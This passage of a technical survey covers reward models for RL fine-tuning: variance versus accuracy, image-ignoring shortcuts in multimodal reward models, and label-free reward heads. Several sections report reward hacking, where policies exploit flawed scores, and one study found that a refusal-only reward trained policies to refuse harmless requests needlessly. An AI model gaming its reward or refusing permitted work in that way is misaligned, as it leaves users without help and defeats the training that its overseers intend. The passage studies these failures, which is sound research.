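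Reward variance depends on what the policy is likely to write, so the best reward model depends on the policy too. Razin and colleagues prove this with two good answers, which could be a short caption and a detailed one. One reward model gives 1 to the short caption and −1 to everything else, and the other does the same for the detailed caption. A policy that often writes the short caption and almost never the detailed one learns quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that often writes the detailed caption and almost never the short one. Both policies start with the same expected true reward, so neither is better at the outset. A benchmark that gives reward models a single ranking for all policies cannot capture this dependence.

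Best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, escapes the problem, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

### Experiments on text models

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues needed a true reward they could compute, so they used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, in place of human judgement. They took 41,419 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and relabelled them with ArmoRM. They trained reward models on about 80% of the data and trained the policy, a small open model called Pythia-2.8B, on the remaining 8,284 prompts.

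The experiments used six reward models. Five were trained on different mixtures of answer pairs, ranging from all from the policy itself to all from UltraFeedback. The sixth was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which brings them closer together without changing their order. All scores were then put on a common scale.

| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
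|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, flattened | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself (the true reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The training algorithm was RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. Here each prompt had two answers, so each answer's advantage was its score minus the other's.

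The flattened ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on ArmoRM itself was also slower than training on one of its imitations, even though ArmoRM defined the true reward. With longer training, policies trained on learned reward models levelled off sooner, and their true reward could fall as reward hacking set in. Accurate reward models also moved the policy less from its starting point for the same gain in true reward.

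The correlations are less uniform than the headline result. Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller policy and several variations, comparing six reward models each time. These are the correlations with reward gains after one epoch:

| Setting | Variance and gain in the training score | Variance and gain in true reward | Accuracy on the policy's answers and gain in true reward | Variance and accuracy averaged, and gain in true reward |
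|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, average variance equalised | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Variance predicts gains in the training score very well, partly because more spread-out scores show a larger gain for the same change in policy. The true reward has a fixed scale, which avoids this problem, and variance alone strongly predicts gains in it only for Pythia-2.8B. The average of variance and accuracy is a better predictor than either alone in every row. Each row has only six reward models, so the individual figures are rough.

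A separate experiment used four publicly available reward models with very different scores on RewardBench, a text benchmark of preference accuracy. For a Llama-3.2-1B policy fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, RM-Tulu-V2-8B, which scores 74.5 on RewardBench, raised the true reward most, by 0.320. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which scores 90.9, raised it by 0.278. For the instruction-tuned version of the same policy, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B raised the true reward more than RM-Tulu-V2-8B did, by 0.124 compared with 0.097.

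This supports the claim that different policies need different reward models, but only at small scale. In a repeat of the test on three policies of roughly 3 billion parameters, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had the highest average gain on all three, although the differences on one were within the noise. The study included reward models of up to 8 billion parameters, but no policy larger than about 3 billion.

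### What rescaling the scores changes

Reward models' variances can be compared only if their scores share a scale. Razin and colleagues sampled 10 answers to each of 500 prompts and divided each reward model's scores by their standard deviation over all 5,000 answers. This makes the total variance 1, so the reported reward variance is roughly the share that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. For ArmoRM, that share is only about a quarter. The rest comes from differences in average score between prompts.

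The arbitrary zero point of Bradley–Terry scores cancels out of the advantages, but it still matters when rewards are divided by their overall standard deviation. When the zero point differs widely between prompts, it inflates that standard deviation, and the division shrinks the useful gaps within each prompt. The last row of the table above instead scales every reward model to have the same average variance within prompts. With that scaling, accuracy on the policy's own answers predicted true gains better than the originally measured variance did.

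GRPO goes further by dividing by the standard deviation of each group of answers. If a group contains each of the four captions once, their advantages, from worst to best, are:

- −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 with the narrow model
- −0.87, −1.01, 0.47 and 1.41 with the wide model

The 62-fold difference in initial speed disappears, and the narrow model is now about 7% faster because its ranking is correct. The usual formula, given for example in *Structured Role-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), adds a small constant to the standard deviation, so the correction fails only when the scores are nearly identical.

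So for GRPO, the overall scale of the scores matters much less than the theorem suggests. But if the narrow model's gaps of 0.01 are mostly random error, GRPO magnifies that error into full-sized updates. Razin and colleagues raise the same concern about multiplying all scores by a constant, which did not change the trends in their preliminary tests. Rescaling also cannot help with an outstanding answer that the policy rarely writes. If each response has a 1% chance of being that answer, about 92% of groups of eight won't contain it.

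Razin and colleagues did run GRPO, and again the best reward model varied with the policy, but they describe sampling two answers per prompt. With two answers, the standard formula always assigns advantages of +1 and −1 unless the scores tie, so the size of the gap between them has no effect. These runs therefore provide little evidence about whether variance matters under GRPO with larger groups. The reward model with the lowest variance of the four had the highest average true gain for two of the three policies, though one of those leads was within the noise.

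*ReDit* (2025) proposes dithering, which means adding random noise to the rewards to raise their variance. It cites Razin and colleagues' theorems as showing that training time is inversely proportional to variance. But the theorem about training time gives only a minimum, so higher variance doesn't guarantee faster training. Noise that averages to zero also leaves every answer's expected reward unchanged, so it doesn't change the exact gradient that the theorem describes. If dithering helps in practice, the reason is probably something else, perhaps how GRPO handles groups whose rewards are all equal.

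### When separation does harm

The formula for the initial rate of improvement also implies that a larger spread makes the policy worse faster when the correlation $\rho$ is negative. A reward model that gave the four captions 0.9, 0.2, −0.9 and −0.8, from worst to best, would have the same variance of 0.55 as the wide model, and the true reward would initially fall exactly as fast as the wide model raised it.

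A milder version of this appeared in the experiment with public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all six policies and always produced the largest gain in its own score, but never the largest gain in true reward. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy, RM-Gemma-2B raised its own score by 0.870 and the true reward by 0.243, while GRM-Llama-3.2-3B raised its own score by only 0.418 but the true reward by 0.272.

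The correlation can also change during training. A reward model may be reliable on ordinary answers but unreliable on the unusual ones that score highest, and training moves the policy towards those high-scoring answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats this as the core of reward hacking, since a good fit to existing labels does not guarantee reliability on the answers that optimisation favours. Wide gaps between the rewards for different answers move the policy towards these unreliable regions sooner. Razin and colleagues suggest training reward models to put a larger margin between answers, but this would be risky if the margin were based on length or style.

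Training can stall even when the true reward varies widely between answers. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Princeton group, analyses a policy that can give one excellent answer, one mediocre answer and several bad ones, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. If the mediocre answer starts out much more common than the excellent one, training on the true reward first pushes nearly all the probability onto the mediocre answer. The variance in reward then collapses and progress stalls. The rarer the excellent answer was at the start, the longer the stall lasts. A faulty reward model that gives the mediocre answer −1 prevents this, and the policy moves straight to the excellent answer.

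Choosing the reward with the higher initial variance would be a mistake here. If the initial probabilities are 1% for the excellent answer, 30% for the mediocre one and 69% for a bad one, the true reward has a variance of 0.70 and the faulty one only 0.04. Razin and colleagues' theorem still holds, because it only sets a minimum time. But a high initial variance doesn't guarantee that training will stay fast.

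The same effect can make a more detailed reward, such as partial credit, worse than a simpler one, even when every part of it is correct. Shang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with GRPO on prompts that each set two formatting rules. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each rule the answer followed, and the other gave 1 only if it followed both. When one rule was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only that rule, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When the rules were about equally easy, both versions usually worked.

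### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Accuracy still has some predictive value. To measure how much, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same text data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the copy's accuracy with the share of the achievable gain that a policy made when optimised for the copy.

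The rank correlation between reward model accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy still led to policies of quite different quality. The correlation was weaker within some subjects. For mathematics prompts, it was 0.61 with best-of-N and only 0.15 with PPO. Drawing the test answers from the policy itself did not consistently strengthen the correlation, but including more answers per prompt did.

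These positive correlations contrast with the negative one for Pythia-2.8B, but the two experiments compared different kinds of reward models. Wen and colleagues varied the amount of label noise, which directly affects accuracy. Razin and colleagues deliberately included a model with perfect accuracy and almost no separation on half of the prompts. How well accuracy predicts success depends on what else differs between the reward models.

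Shang and colleagues tried to improve accuracy as a measure of reward models. Their version does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse answer scores below the policy's average, because training will usually make such an answer less likely. In tests with 13 reward models and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, it usually predicted gains in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

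All of these experiments used text. The proofs also apply to images, which can be part of the prompt $x$, but the size of the effect may differ in multimodal training. In some multimodal systems too, higher preference accuracy does not lead to larger policy gains, though the reasons may be unrelated to variance. The closest multimodal work, *MMR1* (2025), proves the complementary result that the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance. *MMR1* uses this to choose training prompts, so it compares prompts under a given reward. Testing Razin and colleagues' claim would require training the same multimodal policy on the same prompts, separately with each of several reward models that are equally accurate but differ in how widely they spread the scores of its answers.

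## Reward models that predict the label without using the image

A reward model may learn to match annotators' labels without using the image. An annotator has to look at the photograph of the sleeping dog to know that "next to a cat" is false, but if most rejected answers in the training data are correct answers with something invented added, the model can learn to mark down added details. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Devil Is in the Details* that scalar reward models rely heavily on such text-only shortcuts. These models do well on pairs that resemble their training data and much worse on others.

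### How much the text gives away

The study used three public preference datasets, all covering image descriptions and questions about images:

| Dataset | Training prompts | Source of the preferences |
|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 79,258 | GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, judged four answers per prompt |
| POVID | 16,336 | Its developers inserted false details into standard answers |
| RLHF-V | 5,265 | Human annotators corrected errors in a model's answers |

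Only RLHF-V reflects human judgement directly. Li and colleagues trained a scalar reward model on each dataset with the Bradley–Terry loss, starting from the open model InternVL2-8B. They also trained a text-only control model for each, using the same starting weights and the same pairs with the images removed. The test pairs came from the same dataset but shared no images with the training pairs. These are the preference accuracies, in percent:

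| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

The control models never receive an image, yet their accuracy is within 1.7 points of the standard models'. By itself, this shows only that a model can predict the labels from the text, since a standard model might reach the same accuracy by using the image. The last row suggests that the standard models mostly don't use it, because removing the images at test time lowers their accuracy by only 1.2 to 4.6 points.

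POVID's perfect score probably comes from how its rejected answers were made. Their false details often describe things the question did not ask about, so a model can identify the rejected answer by its irrelevant description. When Li and colleagues slightly reworded both answers in one such pair, neither the standard model nor the control preferred the correct answer. Length is another cue, but balancing it in the test sets lowered the control models' accuracy only slightly.

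Some text cues are legitimate, since an answer can be off topic or badly written whatever the image shows. *BaseReward* found that preference data without images can improve a multimodal reward model. A text cue becomes a problem when it predicts the label only in the dataset it came from.

### Accuracy on other datasets

Testing each standard model on all three datasets exposes the problem:

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
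|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

The models average 91.4% accuracy on the dataset each was trained on and 68.1% on the others. The POVID model is perfect on its own data but does slightly worse than chance on RLHF-V.

The amount of training data explains little of this. When Li and colleagues cut VLFeedback to 3,000 prompts, average accuracy on the other two datasets fell only from 79.3% to 78.8%, still well above the 53.9% of the POVID model, which was trained on five times as many prompts.

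Accuracy could also drop because the datasets contain different questions or use different standards. To isolate the role of text, the team ran each text-only control on the unfamiliar test sets and separated the pairs it ranked correctly from those it got wrong. They then measured how much less accurate the standard model was on the pairs the control got wrong, and called this difference shortcut-failure degradation. It averaged 39.5 points across the six combinations of training and test data, ranging from 14.2 to 57.5.

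This measure probably overstates the dependence on text. Both models can get a mislabelled or confusing pair wrong for unrelated reasons, so even a reward model that uses the image well would show some degradation. Changing the training reduced the degradation in all six combinations, which is stronger evidence of the dependence.

### Training on the pairs that need the image

The remedy uses a text-only model to find the pairs that require the image:

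1. Start with two copies of the same network. The main model sees the image and the text, and the helper sees only the text.
2. For each training pair, compute the Bradley–Terry loss of the main model, $\mathcal{L}$, and of the helper, $\mathcal{L}_t$.
3. Multiply the main model's loss by the weight
$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t},$$
treating $w$ as a constant when computing gradients.
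4. After training, discard the helper. The main model then costs no more to run than an ordinary scalar reward model.

Suppose the main model ranks a pair correctly with a gap of 0.8, for a loss of 0.37. If the helper also ranks it correctly, with a gap of 3, its loss is 0.05 and the weight is 0.12. If the helper instead scores the wrong answer higher by 0.8, its loss is 1.17 and the weight is 0.76. The pair that the helper misranks from the text alone therefore counts more than six times as much.

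Li and colleagues also interpret the weight as $w \approx 1/(2-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the fraction of the uncertainty remaining after reading the text that is removed by seeing the image. The weight is 0.5 when the image removes none of this uncertainty and 1 when it removes all of it.

The formula can give mislabelled pairs more influence relative to pairs that can be solved from the text alone. If both models rightly prefer the answer that the label rejects, and by the same margin, the pair's weight is 0.5, about four times that of the easy pair in the example. The method also gives less weight to pairs where the text reveals a real fault.

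Even so, average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Smaller versions of the model, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on unfamiliar data. Letting the standard model divide each image into up to 12 pieces instead of 6 gave it finer detail but barely reduced the degradation.

The team also tested the reward models with best-of-N, choosing among 64 answers from InternVL2-8B. GPT-4o graded the chosen answers on MM-Vet, on LLaVA-Bench, which tests helpfulness and reasoning, and on MMHal-V, which tests for invented content. Higher is better on all three:

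| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

The standard POVID reward model lowered the LLaVA-Bench score despite its perfect accuracy on its own data, and the standard RLHF-V reward model lowered the MM-Vet score. With reweighting, every reward model raised the score on every benchmark compared with using no reward model.

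### What a policy learns from a flawed reward

Li and colleagues did not train a policy against their reward models, but the usual training objective shows what a reward that ignores the image would do. Let $r(q,y)$ be its score for answer $y$ to question $q$. For an image $v$, the best policy's odds between two answers are

$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid v,q)}{\pi(y_2 \mid v,q)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid v,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid v,q)}\; e^{(r(q,y_1)-r(q,y_2))/\beta}.$$

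The last factor is the same for every image, so the reward pushes the policy towards the same answer whatever the image shows. Suppose a policy names the animal on a sofa correctly 90% of the time, for cats and dogs alike, and the reward model always scores "cat" one point above "dog". With $\beta = 1$, accuracy rises to 96% on photographs of cats and falls to 77% on photographs of dogs. If the two are equally common, overall accuracy falls to 86%.

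Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on deliberately imperfect rewards. These were automatic scoring rules, not reward models trained on preference labels, so the study shows how policies exploit a flawed score but not how often trained reward models have such flaws. In the main task, the policy saw an image and a request and had to decide whether to answer or refuse. The team used GRPO to train Qwen3-VL models of four sizes with three rewards:

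- **Refusal only.** This reward compares the policy's decision to refuse or answer with a label that gives the request's risk. It sees neither the image nor a model answer.
- **Reference answer.** This reward also gives credit for using the words of a reference answer, and it reduces the weight of the refusal scores.
- **Image keywords.** This reward adds credit for words on a prepared list of things in the image, and penalises content words found neither there nor in the reference answer.

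A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, evaluated the results with access to the image, the risk label and the reference answer. It counted an output as reward hacking if, for example, the policy refused needlessly or ignored the question. These are the percentages on requests with a clear risk label:

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Reference answer | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
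| Image keywords | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

The refusal-only reward gives 3 points for refusing a risky request and −3 for answering it. For a harmless request, answering earns 1.5 and refusing −1.5. Refusing therefore has the higher expected reward whenever the probability that a request is risky is above one third. Any answer to a harmless request earns the same 1.5, apart from small adjustments for length and repetition, so the reward does little to encourage good answers.

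The evaluator also scored each output from 0 to 10 against the same model's output before reinforcement learning. With the refusal-only reward, the 2B policy's average score fell by 0.98 points while its reward rose. At 32B, 54.9% of outputs were worse than before. With the reference-answer reward, the average score rose at every model size, though 26.4% of the 32B outputs got worse.

Yao and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning creates failures. In several settings, outputs that received a higher reward than the earlier ones showed hacking more often than outputs did overall. This comparison doesn't show whether the earlier output had also failed, so the fall in quality scores is better evidence for their claim.

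Adding image keywords increased hacking at every model size, though the increase at 2B was only about seven of the 320 test requests. Matching words is a poor test of whether an answer fits the image. "A dog sleeps under a grey sofa" would earn credit for "dog", "grey" and "sofa" even if the dog is not under the sofa.

On questions about charts, the team replaced the keyword check with Qwen3-VL-235B, which judged whether the answer's claims matched the image. Hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps only when the verifier is reliable. Their conclusion is plausible, but the experiment changed the task as well as the verifier, and the same large model supplied part of the reward and graded the results. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) is less encouraging about model judges. It tested six forms of reinforcement learning on models that process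 sound and video, four of them with rewards from a judge, and none removed the models' shortcuts between sound and video. One judge credited visual descriptions about three times as often as audio ones, which pushed the policy towards visual descriptions.

The training algorithm also affects how far a policy exploits a bad reward. In a stress test that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for most other responses, hacking reached 67–68% with RLOO but 48–53% with GRPO. Yao and colleagues attribute GRPO's lower rate to its division by the group's standard deviation, which weakens extreme rewards.

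### Whether the scalar form is at fault

Li and colleagues' results suggest that this problem comes mainly from the training data. All their standard models had the same scalar design, loss and starting network, but accuracy on unfamiliar data ranged from 53.9% to 79.3% depending on the training set. Reweighting the same pairs raised the average by 10 points without changing the output format. Training a generative model only to name the preferred answer would also reward the use of text cues, although the team did not test such a model on these datasets.

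Shortcuts can arise even when the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct and properly formatted. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained policies on geometry problems after replacing every training image with a grey canvas. When tested with real images, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way improved about half as much as one trained with real images, and a 7-billion-parameter model improved nearly four fifths as much. The team then built problems that a model could solve only by finding a point in a plot, such as giving the x-coordinate of the lowest point. Training on these raised the larger model's accuracy from 42.5% to 87.5% on plots more crowded than any in training, while training with grey canvases produced almost none of the early gain. Adding captions that revealed the answers cut the benefit of real images by nearly two thirds.

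Judges that give their verdicts in text also make little use of images. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, removed the image from the input of six prompted judges. Accuracy fell by 1.9 to 4.0 points on VL-RewardBench, and on a second benchmark two judges did slightly better without the image. The judges tended to favour the more informative answer even when it was wrong. On the second benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with annotators 85.3% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% when they preferred the other.

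Zou and colleagues then had the judge correct both answers against the image, merge them into a reference, and compare the original answers with that reference. GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8%, but was still only 45.3% on pairs where the less informative answer was better.

Reasoning before the verdict usually helps, but not always. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) asked judges to score answers from 1 to 10, then blacked out the image and measured how much of the possible drop in score occurred. A fall from 9 to 7, for example, is 25% of the possible drop. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 both reasoned first, but Gemini's scores fell by 91% of the possible amount on average and GPT-5.1's by only 19%. Turning on reasoning raised the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 from 54% to 68%, but the figure for Qwen3-VL-8B was lower in the reasoning version (18%) than in the ordinary one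 (34%). For LLaVA-Critic-72B, a model trained specifically to judge, it was 15%.

Some of these failures come from poor vision, but many judges see the relevant detail and don't use it. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gave judges a correct answer and a copy with a visual detail changed, and separately asked them about the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B misjudged 30.5% of the pairs, and in over half of those cases it had answered the question about the image correctly. Training a different judge on answers edited in this way reduced its error rate from 23.5% to 14.3%, with fewer errors of both kinds.

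Describing the images before checking the answers' claims can also help a judge. Kumar and colleagues found that this order raised an untrained model's accuracy by 3.8 points on image editing and 1.7 on visual reasoning. However, they note that their reward for consistent verdicts encourages the judge to use the images only if the training data include pairs that a judge cannot decide from the text alone.

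## Two reward models with the same accuracy and different effects

The shortcut experiments varied the preference pairs that a scalar reward model learned from. A different team, Li and colleagues, used no preference labels in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (October 2026). They trained scalar reward models to score a human-written caption above a damaged copy of it. Two of these models had almost the same accuracy on one benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in how well they judged hallucination.

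### Training on damaged captions

Each reward model consists of a frozen Qwen3-VL network, an open multimodal model, and a small linear head. The network reads the image, the prompt and the answer. The head takes the network's internal state $h_t$ at each token of the answer, averages these states, and multiplies the average by a vector of weights $w$:

$$r(x,y) = w^\top \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t\in y} h_t.$$

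Training changes only $w$. The states come from an intermediate layer, four below the top in the 2-billion-parameter (2B) network and twelve below the top in the 8B and 32B networks. In the 4B network, using the best intermediate layer instead of the last layer raised accuracy by 5.8 points.

The training pairs come from simple text edits. For example, a caption that describes two brown horses beside a red fence is edited to make the fence blue. The edited caption is false, but its author, style and number of tokens stay the same. About two thirds of the pairs come from word swaps like this one. In the rest, the edit reorders the sentences and drops some, attaches the end of another caption, or substitutes the caption of a different image. A single processor core can produce 22,000 pairs in ten seconds.

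Training takes $B = 8$ pairs at a time and compares every original caption $y_i^+$ with every damaged one $y_j^-$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{B}\log\sigma\Big(\kappa\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_j,y_j^-)\big)\Big), \qquad \kappa = 0.1.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss applied to 64 comparisons, eight of which compare a caption with its damaged copy. The other 56 compare captions of different images, so the ideal scores can no longer be shifted by a different arbitrary constant for each prompt.

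Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) had already tried a text-only version in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*. Their reward models learned to score the real continuation of a web document above continuations from other documents. Training on 11 million tokens of mathematical web text steadily improved accuracy on two text benchmarks.

Li and colleagues removed the step in which someone compares two answers, but the multimodal version still uses human work. *ViCrit* (2025), which trains models to find a changed detail in captions from the same collection, describes the original captions as exhaustive and human-annotated. Li and colleagues also used the labels in Multimodal RewardBench to choose the layer.

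### What the ideal score measures

If the head could assign any score to any caption, the 56 comparisons between different images would have a simple best solution. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that $y$ appears as an original caption, and $\bar q(y \mid x)$ the probability that it appears as a damaged one. The ideal score is

$$r^*(x,y) = \frac{1}{\kappa}\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\bar q(y\mid x)} + C,$$

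where $C$ is the same for all images. Mathematicians call the fraction a density ratio. A caption scores highly if it is much more common among the originals than among the damaged copies.

Suppose that, of the people who describe the horse photograph, 80% correctly call the fence red and 20% mistakenly call it blue, and that the edit always swaps the two colours. "Red" is then four times as common in the original captions as in the damaged copies, and "blue" is a quarter as common. The correct caption gets the higher score even though one in five of the original captions was wrong.

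The result depends on how the bad examples are made. In a simplified model, Li and colleagues use captions of other images as the bad examples and assume that careless captions are equally common for every topic. Accuracy then cancels out of the ratio, which leaves only the match between caption and topic. Any caption about horses and a fence therefore scores well, even if it gets the fence's colour wrong.

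The ratio also doesn't account for how serious an error is. It measures how little an answer resembles what the editing process produces, which may be a poor guide to the mistakes a policy makes on its own.

The theorem is only an approximation to the trained heads. It leaves out the eight comparisons between a caption and its own copy, and a linear head cannot represent every possible score. For a linear head with a standard penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights, Li and colleagues derive a second result:

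$$w^* = \frac{\kappa}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(-\kappa\, w^{*\top} d\big)\, d\Big], \qquad d = h^+ - h^-.$$

Here $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the averaged states for the original and the damaged caption. The factor in front of $d$ is the probability the head still assigns to the wrong order. The weights are therefore an average of the differences between good and bad captions, in which pairs with a higher probability of the wrong order count more. Changing the mix of edits changes that average, and usually the reward too.

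Other choices mattered much less. Li and colleagues tried 540 combinations of learning rate, $\kappa$ and weight penalty on the 2B model. Every combination produced a model that correctly ranked at least 99.5% of pairs like those in training, and the choice of combination changed benchmark accuracy by 0.03 points.

### A strong score with a narrow source

The 32B head scores 72.4% overall on VL-RewardBench, against 65.8% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The lead comes entirely from the hallucination pairs:

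| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall | Macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B head | 47.5 | 81.0 | 66.3 | 72.4 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 65.8 | 62.4 |

*VL-RewardBench* recommends the macro average because hallucination pairs make up 60% of the benchmark. Some of these pairs come from POVID, whose inserted errors resemble Li and colleagues' edits. The head is therefore strongest on the part of the test that most resembles its training data. By macro average, it trails Zang and colleagues' 7B scalar model, which was trained on preference labels and scored 70.0%.

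GPT-4o is also a weak standard now. It averages 59.7% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, and Hu and colleagues consider it no longer suitable for evaluating the strongest multimodal models. The 32B head averages 59.9% there. The same Qwen3-VL-32B network averages 64.6% when prompted to compare the answers and write a verdict. So the network has knowledge that it can use in a written judgement but that the linear head does not extract, although the head needs much less compute because it generates no text.

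Li and colleagues also compared their damaged captions with RLAIF-V, a public set of preference pairs labelled by AI. They trained 2B models on 15,000 pairs of each kind. The first column below covers five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, and the second covers VL-RewardBench without the 326 pairs that overlap RLAIF-V:

| Training pairs | What was trained | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
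|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with one word changed | Head only | 57.4 | 74.7 |
| RLAIF-V | Head only | 54.4 | 67.2 |
| RLAIF-V | Language model and head | 61.3 | 72.7 |

Damaged captions work better than preference pairs when the language model is frozen, perhaps partly because they contain more than twice as many tokens. Preference pairs become much more useful when the language model is also trained. The experiment shows that a scalar reward model can reach a respectable score without preference labels, but it doesn't show that the labels are unnecessary.

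### Two heads with one benchmark score

The central experiment tests whether a reward model's accuracy shows what it has learned. Li and colleagues sorted their training pairs by how far each edit lowered the rating from CLIP, an older model that rates how well a text matches an image. They then trained two 2B heads on about 15,000 pairs each, one on the quarter with the largest drops and the other on the quarter with the smallest.

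The two heads scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench. On VL-RewardBench, the second head did better on hallucination pairs, with 78.4% against 72.0%, but the first did better on reasoning pairs, with 63.4% against 56.8%.

Each result comes from a single training run. Assuming the two heads' results are independent, the hallucination gap is nearly three standard errors and the reasoning gap is less than two, so the hallucination gap is much better established. In a repeat with the 4B network, the differences were in the same direction. The head trained on edits that CLIP detected scored 63.1% on the five categories and 76.5% on hallucination, compared with 61.5% and 72.1% for the other head.

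It is less clear which property of the edits caused the difference. CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and in 43% of the pairs the edit came after that point, so the rating could not change. The pairs with the smallest drops all came from this group. The training data for the two heads therefore also differed in where the errors appeared in the caption, and probably in caption length.

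Whatever the cause, the experiment weakens the claim that a scalar reward model can only imitate annotators. These heads were trained without any annotator's choices between two answers. Their scores reflect what the frozen network represents and which part of that representation the training comparisons picked out. Such comparisons can come from sources other than annotators' choices.

Another part of the criticism still holds, because the policy receives only one score for the whole caption, which doesn't identify the colour of the fence as the error.

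### When a benchmark column rewards a surface feature

The comparison of the two heads covers five categories and excludes safety, which gave misleading results. The released safety pairs test social bias. Yasunaga and colleagues built them from photographs of people and questions such as whether the person is rich or poor. The preferred answer is always "unclear", and the rejected answer is an unjustified guess such as "poor".

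The heads score 99.8% on this column with a 2B network, 95.1% at 4B, 18.7% at 8B and 74.2% at 32B. Li and colleagues attribute this variation to length. In a related set of heads, the correlation between score and answer length was −0.57 at 2B and +0.44 at 8B, even though the training edits were of the same kind. The loss does not force the effect of length to zero, because most of the comparisons are between captions of different images, and those captions differ in length.

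Length may not be the full explanation. A head that favours short answers should choose "poor" over "unclear", yet the 2B head almost always gets such pairs right. A simpler explanation is that the preferred answer is always "unclear", so the column repeats nearly the same comparison 508 times. A head will pass or fail almost every time depending on how highly it happens to score "unclear", so its accuracy here is weak evidence of whether it recognises bias.

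The column is large enough to reverse the ranking of the 2B and 8B heads. It contains 508 of the 4,711 released pairs, so the 81-point gap between the heads on this column shifts the difference in their overall scores by 8.7 points in the 2B head's favor. The 2B head scores higher overall (70.8% to 65.9%), although the 8B head scores higher on the five categories (65.8% to 60.2%).

It also undermines one test of the theory. Li and colleagues trained one full 2B model with captions of other images as the bad examples and another with same-image edits. The first scored 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench and the second 58.2%, as the theory predicts. But on the bias column they scored 22.4% and 45.1%. If that column had its usual share of the pairs, this gap accounts for the entire difference in their overall scores.

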